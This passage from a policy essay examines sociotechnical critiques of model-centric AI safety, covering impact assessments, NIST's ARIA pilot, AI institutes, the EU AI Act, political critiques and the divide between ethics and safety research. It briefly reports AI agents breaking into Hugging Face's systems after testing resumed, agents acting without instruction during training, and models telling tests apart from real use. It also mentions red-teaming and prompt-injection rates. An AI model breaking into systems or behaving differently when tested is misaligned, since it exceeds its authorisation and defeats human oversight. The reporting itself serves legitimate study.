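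Canada's questionnaire partly bears out this worry. It gives slightly more weight to data (55 points) than to impact (52 points), and a team can earn all its impact points without speaking to a claimant. According to Research Money, the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey made the related criticism that a questionnaire may be too limited to evaluate a system and that its score leaves room for interpretation. A defender could reply that a fixed list of questions makes departments consider subjects they might otherwise skip, such as barriers for disabled people. Asking claimants to define the impacts for every project would also take far longer than completing the questionnaire, which took 35 minutes or more in an earlier version, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. Both points are fair, and a government could limit wider consultation to the higher impact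 levels.

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst objects to how companies are likely to carry out these assessments. Regulators depend on what a company knows about its own system, so the company always has some discretion over what to examine and write down. Selbst expects it to use that discretion to make money and avoid liability. *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early paper on Canada's tool, counted as a merit that an assessment is evidence of due diligence and can limit liability. On Selbst's view, this also gives companies a reason to write assessments to protect themselves legally.

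He therefore separates two goals. The first is to make companies think about harm early and prevent it, which he thinks will be hard to achieve fully in the short term. The second is to produce records that regulators and researchers can learn from, which can succeed even when companies comply only partly. He also hopes that routine documentation will gradually change how engineers work. The insurance assessment supports the second goal because anyone can find its contradictions. New York's experience shows a limit to this, because an employer that decides the law does not apply to it leaves no record. Partial compliance is more useful if organisations also have to publish their reasons for thinking they are exempt.

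### Has an assessment prevented a harm?

None of the studies, audits and official documents described here shows that an algorithmic impact assessment prevented a harm, or that assessments never do. *Null Compliance* and the Comptroller's audit measured whether organisations complied. During a review of Canada's directive, stakeholders asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to examine whether the existing requirements work, which suggests they did not think anyone had established this.

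Successful assessments would be hard to identify in the Canadian record. A department that dropped a dangerous project after its first assessment would not have to publish anything, because departments must publish assessments only for systems that are about to go into use. When a project continues, the public sees the second assessment but not the first, so outsiders cannot tell what the team changed in between. Publishing both would take little extra work and would show whether assessments lead to changes, though not whether those changes made anybody safer.

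A researcher could also compare systems just above and just below a boundary between levels, since they are similar in risk but subject to different requirements. There are probably too few published assessments for this, and teams can influence which side of the boundary their system falls on, because they can run the online questionnaire as often as they like before publishing and the government cannot see their earlier answers.

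Records kept after a system is in use may provide better evidence. The Government of Canada's 2024 draft would have made departments record complaints, unexpected effects and when staff overruled the software, and use those records to correct problems. If departments published them, readers could check whether the assessment had predicted the harms that occurred. Even a correct prediction would help only if the right duties followed. A system like Michigan's, which accused people of benefit fraud, might well have scored high enough in Canada to require a human decision, but many of the Michigan findings that involved staff were also wrong.

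## The sociotechnical view in official frameworks and institutes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and standards for the federal government. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes AI systems as socio-technical because people's behaviour and social conditions affect how they work. Governments can easily adopt such wording, so their agencies' later testing, funding and enforcement are better evidence of how far they accepted the idea.

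### Four functions and an unfinished revision

The framework is voluntary and sorts an organisation's work into four functions. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to book appointments. Under *govern*, managers decide who is responsible for the risks, train staff and plan how to retire the system. Under *map*, staff write down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, then make a first decision about whether to build it. Under *measure*, they choose tests, run them in conditions like the hospital's, and give patients a way to report problems. Under *manage*, they rank the risks, decide whether to go ahead, and keep a way to switch the chatbot off.

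Only part of one function in NIST's framework concerns the model, and the decision about whether to build a system comes early, as Selbst and colleagues recommended. But NIST sets no limit on acceptable risk, and nobody checks how organizations apply the framework. A hospital could complete the *measure* function with the developer's benchmark scores and still claim to follow it.

In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress. The changes could leave all four of the framework's functions in place, but they would probably remove some of the advice on who should take part in decisions about risk, since the 2023 text puts that advice partly under diversity and inclusion.

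The plan also gave NIST new work, most of it on models. A task list that NIST (2026) presented in March includes tests related to national security, and evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

### Three ways to test a meal planner

NIST's most direct attempt to put the sociotechnical view into practice is its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. When it launched ARIA in 2024, NIST promised to consider AI "beyond the model", according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems*. Technical.ly reported that about 20 people would contribute, none of them full-time.

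In the pilot, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. The tasks replaced serious risks with harmless ones, which let testers attack the applications safely. A leaked plot twist stood in for leaked private or dangerous information, and an invented landmark for any confidently stated falsehood. However, nobody has shown that a chatbot that avoids revealing plot twists will also protect medical records.

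Each application went through up to three levels of testing. For the meal planner, *model testing* used eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for people with a nut allergy or coeliac disease. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application recommend forbidden ingredients. In *field testing*, people planned a meal to suit their own diet and then answered a questionnaire, including how likely they were to cook the meal. Withholding permitted information also counted as a failure, so an application could not pass by refusing everything.

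Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues. NIST converted their judgements and the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst, and arranged the scores in a tree so that readers can trace an overall score back to individual questions. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes NIST's Mark Przybocki as saying a single number is often insufficient.

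The first four rows below give scores that NIST (2025) published for three of the applications. The last row, calculated from NIST's detailed results, averages only the five questions that annotators answered in both model testing and field testing.

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
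| Overall (the worst of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Field testing, five shared questions | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

Fixed prompts made the travel planner look safer than it did in field testing and the meal planner look much less safe. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's result: users missed faults that annotators noticed, the model handled automated single prompts badly, or the prompts did not resemble what people ask about meals. Annotators also gave the field dialogues low risk scores (last row), which is evidence against the first explanation.

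These results give the predictive claim a little support. Greenberg and colleagues had only 19 field testers, although NIST had mentioned a "large number of human interactions" in an early description of ARIA. They did not estimate the uncertainty of the scores, and they warn against using the scores to rank models. There were only eight prompts for the meal planner, and a better set might have produced results that agreed with the field tests.

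The overall score also depends on how the three levels are combined. Taking the worst level is cautious, since one kind of test may find a danger the others miss, but it meant that eight prompts determined the meal planner's overall score. Averaging the three levels would have given it 4.16.

Annotators did not always agree on what counted as a failure. They found that an application had broken its rules in 49 of the 267 judgements that NIST lists as calibrated (18%). In the uncalibrated judgements, they found a violation in 185 of the 630 cases where they answered yes or no (29%), and could not tell in another 111. All three applications scored almost exactly 7.4 for superfluous information in field testing, which probably reflects the question or the scale, since three different applications are unlikely to be equally wordy.

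ARIA tests people using an application, but it does not test an institution. The field testers had no manager, caseload or targets. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* leaves broader effects, such as those on the workforce, for a possible later expansion. The *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not for oversight or certification, so a bad score has no legal consequence.

A related exercise took place in October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how the organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot and had them attack office software from four companies. The testers also judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for such attacks. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* (2025), the government had not published the results, reportedly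 for political reasons. The method has continued, and NIST's list of publications includes a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, dated September 2026.

### The American institute under three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on industry standards and national security. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

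The institute focused on models before any of these changes, so its change of name in 2025 cannot explain that focus. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang examine the tests that the American and British institutes ran together in 2024 on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers relied mainly on standard benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, hacking and software engineering. One aim was to test marginal risk by comparing o1 with similar models already available.

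The centre's latest guidance focuses more on what people do. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices with two security agencies, for cases in which agents act without instruction during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov, the steps include watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. The containment step addresses a decision that OpenAI's staff made in July, when they resumed testing after fixing only the flaws they knew of. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shortly afterwards. But the practices apply to AI laboratories, not to the hospitals or courts that use the finished products.

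MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on harm from misuse and malfunction, in addition to guidance on cyberattacks. Participants in the workshop behind the road map said that responders need to see into deployed systems and know which company is responsible for what.

### Security and systemic safety in Britain

The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved it away from bias, the subject on which fairness researchers had built much of the sociotechnical critique.

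Mulligan and colleagues call the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) highly model-focused. They cite the cyber misuse section of its 2025 research agenda, in which AISI plans to study what model developers can do to reduce the risk. Much of AISI's published work fits their description, including its tests involving jailbreaks, simulated networks and open-weight models. But its persuasion experiments with the University of Oxford tested models on thousands of people.

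In 2024 the institute announced £8.5 million in grants for research on "systemic AI safety", which concerns the infrastructure and institutions that come to rely on AI. The first round offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects. In July 2025 the institute and outside partners launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The funding for research on how AI systems behave was therefore nearly twice the funding for research on their surroundings. This comparison is rough, because the partners supplied part of the £15 million and neither figure covers the institute's own staff and computing.

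### An evaluation gap, and a pilot with real applications

The International AI Safety Report has gone further than the institutes in its wording. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, which is close to the predictive claim. However, one of their reasons is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a problem with the models themselves that knowledge of hospitals or courts would not solve. They also expect safeguards to fail sometimes, so they discuss ways for society to absorb the damage, such as stronger infrastructure. Dobbe had criticised the previous edition for neglecting what lies outside the technology.

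Singapore has tried testing AI applications, a level between the model and its deployment. In its 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, a foundation set up by the government's media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair had to work out which risks mattered for the organisation's application and then design tests for them.

The organisers drew four lessons. Testers should start from the risks of the particular use. They should expect to create their own test data, because suitable data rarely exists. They should check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, as Neumann and Singh also recommend for finding cascading faults. They can use a model to grade answers if people check its grading.

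These were real products, unlike ARIA's television guide, so the testers could learn things about the setting that no standard benchmark contains. But they mostly tested the software and did not track whether customers or patients were harmed, so the pilot cannot show how well the new tests predict harm in use.

### The EU's duties on models and on uses

The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on those who make general-purpose models and those who build or use AI for high-risk purposes. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a large company's model and an employer uses it to sort applications, all three have duties under the Act.

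The model's developer must document the model and give the software firm the information it needs. If the compute used in training exceeded the Act's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require outside evaluators.

The software firm must manage the tool's risks, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. The firm may assess its own compliance for a recruitment tool, but AI used as a safety component in a product such as a medical device needs an outside assessment. The employer must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is in use. Some employers and public bodies must also carry out the Article 27 assessment.

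These duties are being phased in. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, began in February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, so those for recruitment now apply from December 2027. For the 28 months from August 2025 to December 2027, the Act binds the company that made a model but, in most respects, not an employer that uses it to reject applicants. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to the employer. The European Commission had argued for the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready, and it is easier to write requirements for a few model developers than for every kind of workplace.

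### Where the frameworks place their interventions

Mulligan and colleagues compared several official frameworks by what they protect, who must act and where. The table draws on their comparison.

| Framework | Where it applies | Who acts | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, 2023 | Organisation, application, data, model and output | Anyone who builds, tests or uses AI | Voluntary |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mainly models: red teaming, sharing information, protecting weights | 15 companies | Voluntary |
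| Guidance to US agencies, 2024 and 2025 | Each particular use of AI | The agency | Binding on agencies |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models and high-risk uses | Developers, product makers and users | Law, partly postponed |
| EU Digital Services Act | A platform's design and the use people make of it | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Law |
| AISI research agenda, 2025 | Mainly models and developers' safeguards | The institute's researchers | None |

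The frameworks that cover whole deployments mostly have limited legal force. NIST's framework is voluntary, the guidance to American agencies covers only the government, and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. The Digital Services Act is the main exception, though it covers only very large platforms and search engines.

Mulligan and colleagues prefer the guidance for American agencies as a template because it starts from a specific use, such as deciding claims in one programme. The Trump administration reissued it in 2025, after the change of government. Agencies must consult the people a system affects, but they choose how. They also test their own systems, and the guidance only recommends that the testers not be the people who built the system.

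Mulligan and colleagues decide who should do each job using criteria from the regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: a body's independence, relevant expertise, practical capacity to act, and claim to represent those affected. An AI developer usually has ample technical capacity but little independence. This objection is more precise than the general charge that official safety work serves industry, because it identifies which jobs a developer could reasonably keep.

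They apply the test to sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. Such images can end up in training data, a model can produce them, and people can circulate them. Whoever compiles a dataset is best placed to remove the images, since that keeps them out of the training data of every model that uses it, but charities that work with victims know better which images to remove. The model's developer can filter its output. Websites can take images down when a victim complains, as a 2025 American law requires, and payment companies can stop serving sites that sell them.

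In this example, a sociotechnical analysis leads partly back to the model, because the output is itself the harm. Mulligan and colleagues accept that controls on the model are necessary and object only to relying on them alone. They cite laws and companies' promises as evidence but give no figures on whether this kind of abuse has become less common since.

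## Political critiques of model-centric safety

Mulligan and colleagues asked which organisation is best placed to prevent a given harm. Other critics think that question comes too late, because somebody has already decided what counts as a harm and who pays to study it. Some argue that technical work on safety hides political choices, and others that it follows the interests of the companies that fund it. Critics of the debate about human extinction argue that it distracts from present harms and helps the largest firms. Two researchers at the AI Now Institute accuse AI firms of replacing established safety standards with looser ones. Testing a model cannot settle claims about power and motive, but researchers have tested parts of each argument.

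### Political choices presented as engineering

Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, argued that people who build decision-making software are political actors, whether or not they see themselves that way. By politics he meant the ways a society distributes rights, status and resources. Software affects that distribution when it influences who gets a job or where police patrol. Someone who says "I'm just an engineer" therefore helps keep things as they are. Green's examples include a neural network that classified crimes as gang-related. When critics warned that it could hurt minority communities, one of its senior authors replied that it was basic research.

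Green doubted that ethics codes would help much, since they rarely include penalties or state which outcomes are just. In one small experiment, showing software engineers their professional association's code had no effect on their behaviour. He also extended Winner's argument about politics in artefacts. He argued that a court's risk score could pass every test of accuracy and fairness and still reinforce injustice by making an unjust practice look legitimate and delaying larger reforms.

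Researchers can test part of this. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out a method for field experiments that measure whether a pretrial score changes judges' decisions and makes them fairer. Such an experiment cannot show whether a legislature that adopts a score loses interest in abolishing cash bail. Researchers would have to compare states that adopted scores with similar states that did not, and count the reforms that followed. Kentucky is a counterexample to the simplest version of Green's claim, because one law introduced both its risk scores and a bail reform, although the reform did not last.

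Green was writing about fields such as criminal justice and welfare, not about general-purpose models. His argument is weaker for harms that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as a man-made epidemic, and stronger when a developer decides who may use a dangerous capability. For example, OpenAI chose which customers would get GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking tools. Tests of Astra could show how dangerous those tools are, but not who ought to have them.

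Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar point in *Nature* in 2020, urging people to ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tried to measure whom computer vision research serves. They linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Among the papers cited by patents, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from half in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The researchers also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in 2025.

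These figures depend on a broad definition of surveillance, which includes gathering any data that someone could connect to a person. Kalluri and colleagues identified surveillance patents by searching for indicator words. This method could also count software that helps a car avoid pedestrians, because that software extracts data about human bodies. Patents may also never become products. The study is good evidence that surveillance patents draw on academic research, but it does not show that anyone gained or lost power as a result.

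Few researchers discuss such consequences in their papers. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports a close reading of 100 highly cited machine learning papers. Of these, 71 mentioned no societal need, and only two mentioned that the work might do harm.

### Company money and computing

Meredith Whittaker, who co-wrote AI Now's 2018 proposal for impact assessments, contended in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from new scientific ideas. Because a few companies control both, she argued, they influence what academics can study and therefore what the public knows about AI. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. The AI Now Institute repeated the argument in 2025, adding that the companies that own the computers benefit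 from the field's belief that bigger models are better.

Studies find different levels of industry influence depending on how they measure it. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Of those published between 2018 and 2022, 10% acknowledged industry funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. *Automating Ambiguity*, which also counted employment and other ties, found links to large technology companies in 58% of the highly cited papers it examined from 2018 and 2019, more than five times the share a decade earlier. Counting acknowledgements also misses free computing time, which is closer to Whittaker's concern.

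Industry-funded papers were more often highly cited (12%) than papers with other funding (4%) or none (2%). Company money may buy influence, or companies may fund researchers who were already doing well.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the argument on safety research itself. It compares 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, and only the universities still paid much attention to ethics and bias, as Whittaker would expect. However, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. If company interests were the main reason for this neglect, the university share should be much higher.

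Strauss and colleagues argue that universities cannot study deployed systems without the companies' records of conversations and failures, so academics depend on company data even when they take no company money. Academics may also follow the same fashions as everyone else in the field. Companies do sometimes pay for research that supports the critics. Google DeepMind, for example, employed most of the team behind the three-layer proposal for testing beyond the model.

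*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the social media studies in top journals had industry ties that their authors should have disclosed, but most did not disclose them. Studies with such ties were less likely to examine the effects of platform-wide features. Researchers could make the same comparison for AI safety, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that companies keep most findings about harm secret, so a study of published papers would miss them.

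A lottery would be a stronger test of whether dependence on companies steers research. Suppose a government has computing time for 100 academic teams and receives 300 equally good applications. If it picks the teams at random, a researcher can later compare what the winners and losers published. If dependence on companies does steer research, the winners should publish more on subjects that companies neglect.

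### Extinction stories and attention to present harms

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most things people can, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes have survived in the movement to build such systems, and that its members use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to evade accountability while power becomes more centralised. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety procedures. Dobbe reached a similar conclusion by drawing on the field of system safety, without any argument about eugenics.

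Tracing where a concern came from does not show whether it is justified. Burglary is a real risk even though lock companies profit from fear of it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, regardless of what OpenAI's founders believed about the future of humanity.

The claim that extinction stories distract people is easier to test. *Nature* made this claim in a 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. To show that extinction talk distracts people by increasing hype and investment, for example, a critic must show that hype increased, that extinction talk caused the increase, and that the increase reduced work on present harms. The paper suggests that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and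 the fear. It concedes that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether existential risk narratives change what individuals worry about. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential risk headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group.

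| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses. Only the 0.42 drop suggests distraction. That drop narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the third and largest study did not reproduce it. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

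These experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people care less about bias or job losses. The safety blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from them that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". This goes too far, because a person can rate two worries equally highly, but a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

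A researcher could test whether concern about extinction distracts institutions from present harms by counting hearings, bills and grants on those harms before and after extinction became a prominent subject in 2023. The British institute's decision to drop bias from its remit fits the critics' account. But the White House's instructions to NIST show that governments that dislike work on bias can stop it without appealing to extinction risk.

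Experts' worries do not divide neatly into present and future either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts each chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and the centralisation of power, which is Gebru and Torres's concern, came second with 23.5%. Dangerous model capabilities received 21.6%. Asking about the next five years probably reduced the votes for more distant dangers.

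Warnings of extinction may not even win much support for regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health. They argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public pressure. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

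### Looser standards under familiar names

In April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute published *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a critique based on the older profession of safety engineering. They accused AI companies and some safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing what those terms require. Their main concern was military uses of AI.

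Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. They argue that no public body has set such a limit for AI, so companies have been setting their own.

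They then compare the older meanings of three terms with those that AI companies use.

| Term | In safety engineering or security | In AI safety, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings in a particular use | Making a model follow people's intentions, or limiting the spread of its capabilities |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting | Support for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, or a way to set a target |
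| Red teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to it | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

The older standards also set numerical limits, called *safety integrity levels*, on how often a protective function may fail when someone needs it. Level 1 allows failure on 1% to 10% of occasions, while level 4 allows it on 0.001% to 0.01%. An engineer assigns a level to a particular function in a particular system, after working out what would happen if it failed. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% failure rate against prompt injection in OpenAI's tests with these levels would therefore mislead a buyer, even though the figure falls within the range for level 2.

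Khlaaf and Myers West worry that military buyers will make this kind of mistake. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate large models for military use. They write that the task force evaluated general capabilities instead of starting from established safety standards, and that the department then moved on to an office for rapid experimentation. They also quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

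Their comparison of documents is good evidence that the terms have changed meaning. It does not show that the new meanings led anyone to approve an unsafe weapon, and military secrecy makes that hard to find out. Independent engineers with clearance could take a system that the department had approved based on capability tests and check whether it would still be approved under the military's existing safety standard.

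A developer could reply that the older methods need a specific use, which a general-purpose model does not have when the developer decides whether to release it. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that bringing systematic safety thinking into capability evaluations can be useful. The two kinds of test can coexist as long as an army does not treat a developer's decision to release a model as evidence that the model is safe for choosing targets.

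It is less clear that fear of extinction loosened the standards. Many people who fear it want development to slow down, which would also delay military use. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) offers a possible link between the fear and the looser standards. Extinction stories make China "winning" seem more dangerous, so a government can present haste as a safety measure, even though the rivalry may itself add to the danger. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a loose idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. This helps explain how American controls on chip exports, which are mostly about competition with China, could also count as safety policy.

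### What companies did when governments proposed rules

The dispute over California's SB 1047 is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe mainly serves the largest AI companies. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered only the largest models and aimed to prevent mass casualties and very costly damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic decided after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Center for AI Safety helped to sponsor the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Safety researchers had already called for binding rules in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and enforcement powers.

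Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, in part, he said, because it regulated models by size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. A sociotechnical argument therefore helped justify rejecting a binding rule that the biggest companies did not want. The argument may still be correct, but the veto shows that companies can benefit from either side's account of where harm comes from.

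The companies have been more supportive of milder laws. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. After the governor negotiated changes to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. This support is evidence against the view that they use safety only to avoid accountability. However, both also called for a federal law, which could replace stricter state laws, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a political fund that campaigned against one of the New York act's sponsors.

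In 2026 employees of AI companies also signed a letter on pacing AI development. Employees have little to gain from annoying their employers, so the letter is hard to explain as a company tactic. But a slower pace could protect companies that are already ahead, depending on who has to slow down.

The critics' best evidence from 2026 is the White House accord that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. Critics can argue that, after years of warnings about catastrophe, the companies accepted promises that they could largely supervise themselves. Another reading is that two of the companies had asked for a federal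 law and the government offered only this. The audits may provide better evidence. If the companies keep the reports private, outsiders will have little reason to trust the accord, but a published report that delayed a profitable release would be hard to dismiss as public relations.

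## Attempts to join AI ethics and AI safety research

Some critics of model-centric safety have tried to work with the researchers they criticise. The two groups are usually called *AI ethics*, which studies fairness, accountability and the present effects of AI, and *AI safety*, which studies how to keep capable systems from causing harm, including human extinction. Both study how AI goes wrong, but they mostly publish in different places and learn from different colleagues.

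### How far apart the fields are

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, found that the AI safety community sustains itself through four main practices: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. The community's founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to these causes. His fund closed when his company went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

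The Alignment Forum, one of the AI safety community's forums, accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, and Shazeda Ahmed has described it as a substitute for a journal. A safety researcher can therefore build a reputation without an ethics scholar reviewing the work. Ahmed and colleagues studied only the safety community, so their study does not show whether AI ethics is any more open.

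Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and as ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Another 609 matched both. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. The share was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher.

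The overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but the three percentages are consistent if Roytburg and Miller counted only collaborations between two authors who each worked in a single field. Of every 1,000 such collaborations, 469 would join two safety researchers, 362 two ethics researchers, and 169 one of each. In total, 831 would stay within a field. Safety researchers would take part in 638, and 469 of those (73.5%) would be with each other. This calculation leaves out authors with a mixed record, who made up 51% of the authors in the network. The study is therefore good evidence that specialists in one field seldom write with specialists in the other, but not that four in five of all collaborations stay within a field.

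Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship links separate one specialist from another.

| Share of pairs connected within | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If researchers were labeled at random, 21.5% of mixed pairs would be within five steps, so the gap is real. But at five steps an ethics researcher is slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, so AI ethics is a rather loose community by this measure.

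AI ethics and AI safety researchers study more similar subjects than the fields' reputations suggest. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and finds work on a wide range of risks across the whole life of a system, which does not fit the idea that the field is mainly about extinction. Much of this work concerns ordinary engineering problems, such as noisy data or models that fail when conditions change. Peer-reviewed papers are a skewed sample, though, because safety researchers discuss many of their more speculative worries on the forums that Ahmed and colleagues studied.

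### From an article in *Science* to a research agenda

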